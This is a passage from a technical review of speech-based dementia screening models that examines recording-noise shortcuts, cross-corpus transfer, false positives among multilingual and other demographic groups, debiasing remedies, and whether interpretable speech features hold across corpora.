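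*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) trained one emotion classifier on recordings with added coughs that indicated the correct label, and another on the original recordings. As expected, the cough was the most important part of a test recording for the first classifier. It also had a small effect on the second, probably because that classifier's training recordings contained very few coughs.

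The reverberation results are more consistent with a model using recording conditions as a shortcut. In the ADReSSo training set, patients' recordings have less reverberation than controls', and adding reverberation to the speech mostly changed predictions from patient to healthy. A model would behave this way if it had learned to associate reverberation with controls, but also if it relied on pauses, because reverberation fills the gaps between words. Separating the two explanations would require a test that changes the reverberation but not the apparent pauses.

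To test detectors of fake speech, Rubio and colleagues recommend changing the non-speech parts of a recording, since this leaves the traces of speech synthesis intact. Adding four seconds of silence or hiss at the start or end raised one detector's error score more than 40-fold, though from a very low level. Loud noise throughout the recording raised it about sixfold. The same test would be less conclusive for Alzheimer's disease, because long silences can be a sign of impairment.

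A more informative test would be to exchange the backgrounds, putting noise from patients' recordings behind controls' speech and vice versa, at the same loudness relative to the speech. If the predictions changed to match the group the noise came from, the model would be relying on the background. If both kinds of noise had the same effect, the model would only be sensitive to noise in general.

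The distinction between ordinary sensitivity to noise and a learned shortcut matters more for choosing a remedy than for the person taking the test. If a running fan changes the score, the score contains construct-irrelevant variance, whether or not the training data linked fans to dementia. More varied training recordings might fix ordinary sensitivity, but they won't remove a shortcut if the new recordings have the same link between noise and diagnosis.

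### Can software remove the cue?

Noise reduction worked well for Liu and colleagues, lowering their accuracy in predicting the diagnosis from silence in the Pitt recordings from 98.9% to 63.1%. Results on other recordings are mixed. In *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets*, neither the ADReSSo organisers' processing nor the researchers' own consistently made the diagnosis harder to predict from non-speech. Noise reduction alone made it easier when the classifier used wav2vec 2.0 features. In the Chilean recordings, noise reduction failed by itself but brought performance close to chance when the researchers evened out the loudness first.

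Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness features contributed most to one classifier's predictions of dysarthria in the TORGO dataset. These features depend on the distance to the microphone as well as on the speaker. After the researchers equalised the loudness, the classifier scored about the same (0.83, compared with 0.82) but relied mainly on other features of the sound. The classifier could therefore perform about as well without relying mainly on loudness, but the new features could still reflect recording conditions.

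Enhancement software can also add distortion of its own. If patients' recordings need more cleaning, the software may distort them more, and a classifier can learn the distortion. Amiri and colleagues tested this with the emotion recordings to which they had added a different noise for each emotion. They cleaned the training recordings with one of two enhancement models and tested the classifier on speech cleaned by the same model. Accuracy was about 75–76% with the faintest noise and reached 85% with louder noise. The same kind of classifier scored only 59.3% on speech that had never contained noise. The extra accuracy can't have come from the emotions, so the software must have preserved the noise cue or turned it into a new one.

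The alternative is to add noise until it no longer distinguishes the groups. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, proposed this for comparing patients with controls. They estimate the noise in a patient's recording from its non-speech parts and add it to a control's recording, then do the reverse. They adjust the volume of the added noise so that it is as loud relative to the new speaker as it was to the original one. Both recordings in a pair then contain both noises in the same proportions.

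With four emotions, the method has to add the noise of the other three groups to every recording. Amiri and colleagues did this at the faintest noise level, using noise estimated from the recordings. Accuracy was 48.0% with the planted noise and 47.8% without it, compared with 82.5% and 44.2% after ordinary training. The shortcut had almost disappeared, and accuracy on clean speech had improved slightly, but it was still well below 59.3%, probably because the extra noise hid some of the speech. With louder planted noise, a gap remained (50.1% with the noise and 37.9% without), apparently because the noise estimates were less accurate.

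The method should do less damage with two groups, since each recording needs only one extra noise. It doesn't address reverberation or differences between microphones, which change the speech itself and so can't be copied by adding background noise.

### Cleaner training data and a separate test

Sun and colleagues tested whether noise removal helps models work on new recordings. They trained classifiers on the original Pitt recordings, the noise-reduced versions, and three smaller datasets drawn from the Pitt corpus. They tested each classifier on held-out recordings from its own dataset and on the Lu corpus, a separate collection of English Cookie Theft descriptions.

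Their measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for patients and the F1 for controls. When classifiers were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, those trained on ADReSS and ADReSSo did best, and the noise-reduced Pitt recordings gave slightly better results than the originals. On Lu, the main classifier instead did best after training on the original Pitt recordings, with a macro-F1 of 0.745, and training on noise-reduced data generally gave worse results.

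The comparison between the two versions of Pitt is the most useful because they contain the same people. ADReSS and ADReSSo also have fewer recordings and different age distributions, so noise removal alone can't explain how models trained on them perform. ADReSSo was a partial exception, because it transferred fairly well with the main classifier, though not with the two simpler ones.

One explanation for the poor transfer is that the model was trained on cleaned speech, while the Lu recordings are unprocessed. To test this, Sun and colleagues cleaned the original Pitt recordings with five enhancement programs, trained a model on each version, and tested it on Lu recordings with and without the same treatment. Matching the treatment helped with all five programs. But results were best when neither set was cleaned, and a model trained on unprocessed speech usually did better than those trained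 on cleaned speech, even on the cleaned Lu recordings. The mismatch therefore explains only part of the loss. The software may have removed useful details of the speech, or the varied noise in the original recordings may have made the classifier less dependent on any one background.

These conclusions rest on a very small test set, Lu, which has 56 recordings, 27 from patients and 29 from controls. If a macro-F1 of 0.745 corresponds to about 42 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from roughly 62% to 84%. A model trained on ADReSSo reached 0.743 on one cleaned version of Lu, effectively the same result. Sun and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, but this doesn't make the test set any larger. Their significance tests compare each model with always predicting the more common label, so they don't establish that one training set is better than another.

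Other research on the same corpus gives a less orderly picture. *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (2026) reports the following accuracies on Lu for models that had no adaptation to it:

| Model | Trained on ADReSS | Trained on Pitt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| XLS-R speech model, left unchanged | 68.9% | 58.1% |
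| XLS-R speech model, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Two of the models did better when trained on Pitt, and the third did better when trained on ADReSS. Sun and colleagues found a similar advantage for unprocessed Pitt across their three classifiers, so the evidence slightly favours Pitt.

Sound-based models also transfer badly in the other direction. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three Mandarin datasets and tested them on Pitt. The AUC was 0.50 to 0.57 with wav2vec 2.0 features but 0.74 with a multilingual text model run on transcripts. The change from Mandarin to English complicates the comparison, but it makes the text model's result more impressive.

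### Audio-language models

Sun and colleagues also tested models that had no training on the dementia labels. Only one of the five, Kimi-Audio, did consistently better than a program that always gives the commoner label, and even this one failed to do so on Lu. Its F1 scores imply the following rates when the prompt contained no examples:

| Recordings | Input | Patients flagged | Healthy people flagged |
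|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | Audio | 61% | 26% |
| Pitt, noise-reduced | Audio | 87% | 66% |
| ADReSS-M, unprocessed | Audio | 65% | 24% |
| ADReSSo, the same recordings after processing | Audio | 89% | 58% |
| Pitt, original | Audio and transcript | 54% | 21% |
| Pitt, noise-reduced | Audio and transcript | 93% | 86% |

Noise reduction made the model much more likely to answer "Dementia" about the same people, perhaps because muted gaps sound like longer pauses. The shift was even larger when the model also had the transcript, which should have steadied the answers because noise reduction leaves the words unchanged. Giving the model one labelled example from each group didn't solve the problem either. The model still flagged about 54% of healthy people in ADReSSo but only 18% in ADReSS-M, even though the macro-F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64.

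Kimi-Audio wasn't trained on these labels, so it can't have learned a link between noise and diagnosis from them. Its answers still depended heavily on how the audio was processed. A clinic that changed its audio software could therefore more than double its false positive rate without changing the model.

### Why did the recordings with the strongest shortcut transfer best?

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the original Pitt recordings transferred best to Lu. This is unexpected because the background in those recordings reveals the diagnosis almost perfectly, so a model might learn the background and then fail on Lu.

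The most likely explanation is that Sun and colleagues' classifiers made little use of the background noise. Liu and colleagues adjusted every layer of a large speech model, so it could learn to detect Pitt's noise. Sun and colleagues left the speech model unchanged and trained only about 169,000 weights on top of it. The results within Pitt support this explanation. Noise reduction lowered Liu and colleagues' accuracy on full recordings by 15 points. It made almost no difference for Sun and colleagues, whose classifiers should have lost much more accuracy if they had depended on the noise.

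This explanation is incomplete, because simpler classifiers could also detect the cue in Pitt silence from standard acoustic features. But in a full recording those features also describe the speech, which may hide a faint difference in the background. Relying slightly on noise would also do little harm. In the earlier hiss example, giving the hiss half the weight of the real signal lowered the AUC at the one-room clinic only from 0.76 to 0.74.

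The same cue might also help a model on the Lu corpus. Maximillian Lu of Greenwich High School recorded most of the participants in local senior and memory care facilities and took the diagnoses from the facilities' files. If patients and controls tended to live in different buildings, their recordings could differ in background noise too, and a model that had learned such a difference from Pitt might benefit. The files also include diagnoses of vascular dementia, MCI and unspecified dementia, so some errors on Lu may come from the kind of impairment rather than the sound.

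The two teams may not have used the same audio. Liu and colleagues started from MP3 files that they describe as the original recordings. TalkBank, the archive that includes DementiaBank, now says it made new MP3 files for the web from noise-reduced recordings. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the current MP3 files could therefore miss the shortcut.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a whole speech model on the original recordings, confirm that it can predict the diagnosis from silence, and then try it on Lu. If the explanation is right, the model should score nearly 100% within Pitt and much lower on Lu, unless Lu has a similar cue. The fine-tuned XLS-R model in *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* comes closest to this test, with 63.5% accuracy on Lu. But it scored only 69.4% within Pitt, so it had evidently not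 learned the background cue, and its result can't show how a model that had learned the cue would score on Lu.

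## How do dialect, accent and a second language become false signs of impairment?

A healthy person who speaks a second language may pause to find a word, use simpler sentences and say less, all of which can be signs of Alzheimer's disease. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often healthy volunteers in Britain were misclassified. The study's best models wrongly flagged 33.2% of multilingual speakers as impaired, compared with 13.2% of people who spoke only English. Cleaning the audio can't solve this, because language background affects the features a speech test relies on.

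### Labels, transcripts and tasks

A way of speaking can affect the score through the training labels, through speech recognition or through the speaking task.

The clearest case of misleading labels is the dataset of the PREPARE Challenge, a competition backed by the US National Institute on Aging. It has recordings of 2,058 people speaking English, Spanish or Mandarin, and every Mandarin speaker has MCI. In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) trained two models on these data, and both labelled every Mandarin speaker as having MCI. The models therefore had perfect sensitivity for Mandarin speakers, but their false positive rate for this group can't be measured because the dataset has no healthy Mandarin speakers.

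Labels can also make an accent look like a sign of health. *CognoSpeak* (2025) describes 126 people who used a British screening system. Of the 63 with dementia or MCI, 53 were white and 10 did not disclose their ethnicity. A model trained on such a group could learn to associate minority accents with good health, and then miss impairment in people who have those accents.

Speech recognition can introduce a bias even when the labels are sound. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, reports that recognisers often make more errors with stigmatised dialects such as African American English. It also notes that software may cut off somebody who pauses for longer than usual, because it has to decide when a speaker has finished. In samples of the PREPARE recordings, Haghbin and colleagues found word error rates (the number of wrong, missing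 and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) of 13% for English, 35% for Spanish and 86% for Mandarin. The Mandarin figure comes from nine recordings and may be too high, because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

Finally, speakers of different languages may be recorded doing different tasks. Over 90% of the Spanish recordings in PREPARE are of sentences read aloud, whereas the English ones include more picture descriptions. People reading aloud don't have to find their own words, so the recordings reveal less about whether they have trouble doing so. Haghbin and colleagues suspect that this is why their models did worse on Spanish.

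### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. In symbols, p(S | C, G) = p(S | C), where S is the score, C is the person's impairment and G is the group. If we know how impaired someone is, learning their first language should not change the score we expect. Command of English affects almost everything in an English speech test, although it isn't part of the construct.

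Suppose each score equals a + bC plus random error, where C is the degree of impairment. If a is higher for multilingual speakers, the test adds the same amount to all their scores, and a separate cut-off for that group would correct it. If b is lower for them, their scores rise less with impairment, so the scores of healthy and impaired speakers overlap more, and no cut-off can fully correct that.

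False positive rates are an imperfect check on invariance. Healthy people differ in memory, so an invariant test will flag more people in a healthy group whose members are closer to impairment. Equal rates don't prove invariance, because a test may be equally bad for everyone.

### Healthy speakers in Sheffield and Bradford

Pahar and colleagues used CognoMemory, the current version of CognoSpeak, in which a virtual agent asks 14 questions, including what has been in the news and where the person went to school. Participants also complete fluency tests, picture descriptions and a reading task. Of the 1,395 participants, 202 spoke English as well as Somali, Chinese or a language common in British South Asian communities. The team recruited them through four community centres.

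The main training set was made up of monolingual English speakers, of whom 56 had dementia, 150 had MCI and 768 were healthy controls. For each test group, the researchers added four fifths of its members to the training data and tested the models on the rest, rotating until they had tested everyone. Everyone in the test groups was healthy, so anyone the models flagged as impaired was a false positive. The table gives the average results for the three best models, all language models fine-tuned on automatic transcripts, with word counts per person calculated from the paper's totals.

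| Healthy test group | People | Average age | Words per person | Flagged as impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger monolingual | 163 | 48 | 1,160 | 12% |
| Older monolingual | 56 | 83 | 1,270 | 16% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 910 | 37% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 800 | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 920 | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 650 | 35% |

Pahar and colleagues calculate from these percentages that 29 of 219 monolingual speakers and 67 of 202 multilingual speakers were falsely flagged. The odds of being falsely flagged were therefore 3.25 times as high for multilingual speakers (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 5.26). The counts are reconstructed by multiplying rounded percentages by group sizes. For the Sheffield group, 35% of 50 is 17.5, which they rounded to 18. Rounding makes little difference to the result, but the interval is only approximate because it treats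 averages over three models as if they were single results for individual people.

Age differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. The Somali speakers were the youngest and had the highest false positive rate, while monolingual speakers had low rates at both 48 and 83. Undiagnosed dementia is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have to affect a large share of people who were mostly in their forties and fifties.

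The gap also cannot come from a link between language and diagnosis in the training data. All the multilingual speakers in that data were healthy, so a model that learned such a link would have flagged fewer of them as impaired. The false positive rate could be even higher in a community with no members in the training data.

The study's biggest limitation is that it had no impaired multilingual participants, because the impaired multilingual people at the community centres didn't speak enough English to complete the test. The models' sensitivity for multilingual speakers is therefore unknown, and an English-only test would be unusable for some of the people who need it.

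### Why did the text models flag more multilingual speakers?

With the three language models, which used transcripts, the gap was statistically significant for seven of the 14 questions, including those about news and school, both fluency tests and the reading task. It was not significant for any question with a classifier that used only acoustic features.

This doesn't make the acoustic classifier a good alternative. Its average accuracy on the six healthy groups was 67%, so it wrongly flagged about a third of them. It treated the groups more equally mainly by making about as many mistakes with monolingual speakers as the text models made with multilingual ones. Acoustic features also showed a gap when the team used them to estimate MMSE scores, with a typical error of 1.8 points for monolingual speakers and 2.4 for multilingual speakers. (These errors could be in either direction, so they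 don't show that the model underestimated multilingual speakers' cognition.)

The text models may have made these mistakes because multilingual speakers said less. Their group averages ranged from 650 to 920 words, compared with about 940 for the dementia patients in the training set. Their recordings were about as long as those of the younger monolingual speakers, so they must have spoken more slowly or paused more. Word count can be a strong cue. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) reports up to 73% accuracy on ADReSS from word counts and age alone. The South Asian speakers in Sheffield said the least, and the models labelled 25% of them as having dementia, the highest share of any group.

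This explanation is untested. Pahar and colleagues also report that word counts did not differ significantly between the diagnostic groups, which would make length less useful to their models. One could test the explanation by shortening the monolingual speakers' transcripts to the same length and counting how many more the models flag.

What people talked about may also have mattered. In answers about news and school, place names were distinctive of people with dementia, while healthy participants also mentioned public figures such as prime ministers. South Asian speakers often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore. A model that associated place names with dementia could mistake an answer about someone's origins for a sign of the disease. But Pahar and colleagues only identified the words that distinguished each group, not those the models used.

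The team also trained models on the Pitt Corpus and tested them on the Cookie Theft task. These models correctly classified 70% of the healthy monolingual speakers and 58% of the healthy multilingual speakers. Pahar and colleagues describe this as a stronger bias than in their own data. The 12-point gap was smaller than the 20-point gap for the best models trained on CognoMemory, but the bias was broader, since the acoustic classifier now showed a significant gap as well. That acoustic gap may reflect recording conditions more than accents. Background noise in the original Pitt recordings predicts the diagnosis, and some multilingual participants made their recordings in busy community centres.

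### What would a positive result mean?

Suppose that 5% of people in each group are impaired and that the test detects 80% of them. The false positive rates from the study would then give these results for 1,000 people in each group:

| Group | Impaired and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Chance that a flagged person is impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 40 | 125 | 24% |
| Multilingual | 40 | 315 | 11% |

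Among multilingual people, the test would send about eight healthy people for further examination for every person it correctly flagged, compared with about three in the monolingual group. A doctor who gave both groups' results the same weight would misinterpret them.

Nobody has measured sensitivity for multilingual speakers, so the 80% is an assumption, and the true figure might be higher. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, raising everyone's score by 0.68 standard deviations would increase the false positive rate from 13.2% to 33.2% and sensitivity among multilingual speakers from 80% to 94%. Even then, only 13% of flagged people would be impaired.

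### Are recognition errors noise or a symptom?

Pahar and colleagues found no significant difference in word error rates between monolingual and multilingual speakers. The recogniser they used for their classifiers got 39% of words wrong for healthy monolingual speakers and 37–43% for the multilingual groups, so a large difference in the number of errors is unlikely to explain the gap. But the team had human transcripts for only 14 of the 101 South Asian speakers, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Whisper, another recogniser, had an error rate of 60% for Somali speakers and 39% for healthy monolingual speakers.

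The kind of error may matter too. The text models showed a gap even on the reading task, where participants don't choose their own words, so the transcripts must have differed mainly because some people misread the text or the recogniser made different mistakes.

Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, added artificial errors to transcripts and found that deleting words harmed detection the most. These deletions disrupted the measures of grammatical complexity and coherence. Two recognisers with the same word error rate could therefore have quite different effects on a diagnosis.

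Equal accuracy can hide such an effect. Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, trained a classifier on human transcripts from ADReSS and tested it on both human and automatic transcripts of the same 48 people. The recogniser got about a third of the words wrong, but accuracy was 88% either way. The types of mistake were very different:

| Transcript | Patients flagged | Healthy people flagged |
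|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Automatic | 23 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Eight people's labels changed, seven of them from healthy to patient. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a damaged transcript resembles impaired speech.

The classifier's accuracy may have held up because most of the recogniser's errors were in common words such as "the" and "is". The error rate for words connected with the picture, such as "cookie" and "sink", was only 14.3%. Healthy speakers used about twice as many of these words as patients did, and removing them from a transcript could change its label from healthy to patient. However, the researchers had adapted their recogniser to Pitt recordings. A recogniser that missed "cookie" and "sink" because of an unfamiliar accent would make a healthy speaker's description seem less informative than it was.

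Speech recognition errors can help or hinder Alzheimer's detection, depending on the recogniser, the patients and whether the classifier's training transcripts contained similar errors. In *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, replacing a small version of Whisper with a larger one raised balanced accuracy on ADReSSo from 73.5% to 78.5%, which suggests that most of the smaller model's extra errors were noise. For Wang and colleagues' early-onset patients, however, automatic transcripts were more informative than human ones.

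If a classifier uses the speech recogniser's errors as a sign of disease, those errors may improve its benchmark accuracy while raising the score of any healthy person whose accent the recogniser handles badly.

### Dialects within one language

There is little direct evidence on dialects. The British study compared South Asian speakers in Sheffield with those in Bradford, two Yorkshire cities with different accents. The models labelled 25% of the Sheffield group and 7% of the Bradford group as having dementia. Pahar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to accent. But the models flagged similar total shares of the two groups, 35% and 31%, and each group had only about 50 people. The models also worked from transcripts, so an accent could have influenced them only through recognition errors. Recruitment at different community centres could have produced other differences between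 the groups.

No published study appears to have tested a dementia classifier on speakers of African American English. The concern rests on indirect evidence, mainly the higher word error rates that Lin and colleagues describe. Grammar could cause problems as well. African American English allows speakers to leave out "is", so "the boy stealing cookies" is a complete sentence. A classifier trained on other dialects might count the missing verb as simplified grammar. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens or whether it changes a diagnosis.

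The existing datasets make such a test difficult. Pahar and colleagues note that the ethnicity of the Pitt participants is unknown, and the PREPARE data record race for only about 8% of people. Even complete records of race would not be enough, since many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and those who do may use it less in a clinic. *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* doesn't test a classifier, but it examines how to include more Black patients in speech research, which could make an accuracy study possible.

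### Differences by sex and age

Researchers have more data on sex, because almost every dataset records it. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) trained acoustic classifiers on speech from 229 people in the Pitt Corpus. One of the best models had a specificity of 86% for men and 68% for women, so healthy women were more than twice as likely as healthy men to get a false positive. Balancing the dataset by diagnosis and sex reduced the difference in specificity from 18 percentage points to 13.

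The AUC in the balanced data was 0.82 for men and 0.77 for women. This suggests that the model was worse at telling healthy from impaired speakers among women than among men, which a different cut-off could not fully correct. The evidence is weak because each test set contained about 12 healthy women, so a 13-point gap amounts to one or two of them. Telephone screening might widen any real gap, since Lin and colleagues report that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

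Human listeners may have the opposite bias. *Exploring Gender Bias in Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 Chinese students to judge recordings in Mandarin and Greek. The students were more likely to attribute Alzheimer's disease to male speakers (odds ratio 1.41), but the effect was clear only in Mandarin.

The results for age are inconsistent. Gulzar and colleagues' model separated the groups better among people aged 66 or over than among younger people. Haghbin and colleagues' models did worst with the oldest participants, and one of them correctly identified only 12% of MCI cases in people over 80. That model had to distinguish MCI from both normal cognition and Alzheimer's disease, a harder task than Gulzar and colleagues' two-category classification.

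### Masking the weights that respond to a group

One remedy is to train a model as usual and then disable the parts that respond to group membership. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, did this for sex, using a language model that reads transcripts. The main version works as follows:

1. Train one copy of the model to predict dementia.
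2. Train another copy, from the same starting point, to predict the speaker's sex, using only healthy people.
3. Find the weights that changed most in each copy.
4. In the dementia model, set to zero the weights that changed a lot in both.

The researchers tested the method in a deliberately extreme case. In the training data, 83% of men and 17% of women had dementia, and the test data reversed these proportions. Masking with a 10% setting reduced the gap between men's and women's false positive rates from 23 percentage points to 3. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well the model finds patients without flagging healthy people, fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

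This is a good result for a small loss, but it comes from one setting chosen from a range, and a developer would have to choose the setting before seeing the test results. The datasets also contained many duplicates, because the researchers drew training sets of 480 examples from only 290 people in the Pitt Corpus.

Sheng and colleagues did not test the method on language or dialect. It can find the group-related weights from healthy speakers alone, so Pahar and colleagues could apply it to their data. But the loss of accuracy would probably be greater, because the weights that respond to slow, simple English probably also help detect dementia, and masking them would remove part of the real signal.

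### Changing the training data or the cut-off

Haghbin and colleagues compared a wider range of remedies on SpeechCARE-AGF, which processes the sound and the transcript separately and then combines them, and on an adapted version of Whisper. They tried adding synthetic speech for groups on which the models performed badly, and penalising a model when another classifier could predict a speaker's group from the model's internal numbers. The most consistent remedy was frequency reweighting, which gives rare combinations of group and diagnosis more weight in training.

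The table shows the best overall remedy for each model. Each figure is the share of people the model classified correctly, averaged over the healthy, MCI and Alzheimer's categories, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Over 80 | Men | Women | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechCARE-AGF, original | 46% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 45% |
| With converted voices and reweighting by age | 61% | 62% | 70% | 66% | 43% |
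| Whisper model, original | 46% | 60% | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| With reweighting by language | 58% | 63% | 68% | 68% | 54% |

Both remedies helped the oldest participants considerably but opened a gap between men and women. In SpeechCARE-AGF, the gap between English and Spanish speakers grew from about 12 points to 23. Reweighting the Whisper model by language helped speakers of both languages but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at 14 points. A developer who checks only the group that a remedy is meant to help could miss these effects.

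A text model trained only on Spanish raised SpeechCARE-AGF's result for Spanish speakers to 53%, their largest gain in that model. But a service would need a separate text model for every language, and the Whisper model's design didn't allow one. The Spanish test group had only 79 people, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the data. In PREPARE, the formula would cut the weight of each Mandarin speaker with MCI to about 0.13, because only 13% of all participants have MCI. But the dataset has no healthy Mandarin speakers whose weight it could raise. Haghbin and colleagues instead retrained their models on a separate Mandarin collection that included healthy speakers, and reached an F1 of about 0.83. The test set had 19 people, and the confidence intervals extended about 0.10 in each direction.

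Separate cut-offs for each group are simpler, but using them requires knowing which group a person belongs to. They can also shift errors from one group to another. In the Whisper model, they raised the result for people over 80 to 59% but lowered it for people aged 46 to 65.

Raising the cut-off by 0.68 standard deviations for multilingual speakers in Britain would reduce their false positive rate to 13.2%. The effect on sensitivity depends on how much speaking a second language raises the scores of impaired multilingual speakers, whom the study could not include. If it raises their scores by the same amount, sensitivity would be 80%, the same as assumed for monolingual speakers. If it doesn't raise their scores at all, sensitivity would fall to 56%, and the test would miss nearly half of those who are impaired.

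## Do interpretable speech features measure the same thing everywhere?

Another way to deal with shortcuts and unequal errors is to give a classifier only features that a clinician can name, such as pauses, speech rate, pronoun use and vocabulary range. Supporters expect these features to measure impairment because clinicians already recognise them as signs of it. But a feature can be higher in patients than in healthy people in one set of recordings and lower in another.

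### What theory expects

Bose, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Connected Speech Characteristics of Bengali Speakers With Alzheimer's Disease*, summarise the usual findings, most of which come from English speakers. Together with the signs that Cui and colleagues list, they give each feature an expected direction:

| Feature | Expected in Alzheimer's disease | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Longer or more frequent | Finding a word takes longer |
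| Speech rate | Lower | Pauses and slower planning |
| Pronouns | More | "He" replaces a noun the speaker can't find |
| Vocabulary range | Smaller | Rarer words are harder to retrieve |

A test has face validity if it looks as though it measures the right thing, but such a test can still fail. The Woodworth questionnaire for shell shock had face validity, yet it failed to separate students from neurotic patients. *Speech pause and speech rate for evaluating Alzheimer's and mild cognitive impairment* (Cohen, Divers and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies of pauses, and Cohen's poster on the work recommends pauses as "face valid" and "interpretable as reaction times".

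A feature's name can also leave unclear what the software computes. Software usually counts a pause wherever the sound falls below some level, so a soft voice can lengthen the measured pauses and a noisy room can shorten them. Even with perfect detection, "more pauses" could refer to their number, length or position. *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* describes a study in which 15 people with MCI did not pause more overall than 15 controls, but paused more often and for longer between phrases.

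A common measure of vocabulary range, the number of different words divided by the total, tends to fall the longer someone speaks. A patient who says 50 words, 35 of them different, scores 0.70, while a healthy person who says 150 words, 80 of them different, scores 0.53.

The meta-analysis *Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer's Disease* found that patients spoke more slowly than healthy people, but it did not clearly show that they paused for longer. Their pauses were 0.30 seconds longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 seconds shorter to 0.71 seconds longer. Results for both features varied a great deal between studies.

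Some features have a clear name but little connection with cognition. Tran, Restar and Kindo (2026), in *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech*, recommend acoustic features because clinicians can interpret them. In their best classifier of this kind, variation in loudness had the most influence, followed by age, which isn't a speech feature. Loudness depends partly on how far the speaker sits from the microphone.

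### Seventy features in four corpora

Lu and colleagues checked whether 70 named features were higher or lower in the impaired group than in the healthy group. They used four corpora: the Pitt Corpus, NCMMSC (a Mandarin collection from a 2021 competition), and TAUKADIAL and Chou, both of which they describe as Mandarin. For each feature in each corpus, they calculated Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the impaired group's average minus the healthy group's, in standard deviations.

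If silence takes up 30% of impaired people's recordings and 25% of healthy people's, and the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 0.5. A feature has a direction conflict if d is positive in one corpus and negative in another.

By this definition, 59 of the 70 features had a conflict. Silence took up less of the recording for impaired people than for healthy people in NCMMSC, but more in the other three corpora. Impaired people spoke faster than healthy people in NCMMSC and Pitt, but more slowly in TAUKADIAL and Chou. Pronouns and function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") made up a larger share of impaired people's speech in all four corpora.

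The count of 59 is weak evidence that features really reverse between corpora, because the definition includes any reversal, however small. If a feature is unrelated to impairment, d is equally likely to be positive or negative in each corpus. The chance that it has the same sign in four independent corpora is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, so if all 70 features were unrelated to impairment, about 61 would have a conflict. Even a feature with a true d of 0.2 in every corpus would have a conflict about 39% of the time from sampling error alone, given samples of this size. The count does suggest that few features had a strong effect in the same direction everywhere.

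The stable features should be interpreted with the same caution. If all 70 features were useless, about nine would keep the same direction by chance, and 11 did. Some of the 11 also overlap. Pronouns are function words, so the pronoun ratio and the function-word ratio tend to rise together. Another stable feature was timestamp coverage, apparently the share of a recording that the transcript's time markers cover. No theory of Alzheimer's disease predicts a change in time markers, so a constant direction isn't enough to show that a feature measures impairment.

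### Leaving one corpus out

Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers on three of the corpora and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each corpus had been the test set. This is leave-one-corpus-out testing. They used only the training corpora to select and scale features. Their text model, which used numbers from the multilingual language model XLM-R, had an average AUC of 0.769, but only 0.520 on the worst corpus. The table compares it with a classifier based on wav2vec 2.0, which uses the sound. (The text model's TAUKADIAL figure follows from its average.)

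| Test corpus | Text model, AUC | Sound model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Pitt | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| TAUKADIAL | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Chou | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The two highest results for each model are probably inflated. Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English*, report that TAUKADIAL has 507 recordings, 261 in Chinese and 246 in English. Lu and colleagues list 507 recordings for their "Mandarin" part of TAUKADIAL and 261 for Chou. According to Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*, the Chou corpus is the Mandarin part of TAUKADIAL. Lu and colleagues therefore seem to have included the Chou recordings twice, so a model tested on those recordings would already have trained on them.

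The scores make this more likely. When Ikeuchi and colleagues trained acoustic classifiers on part of the Chou corpus and tested them on the rest, the AUC was only 0.67. It is hard to see how an acoustic model trained entirely on other people's speech could reach 0.96.

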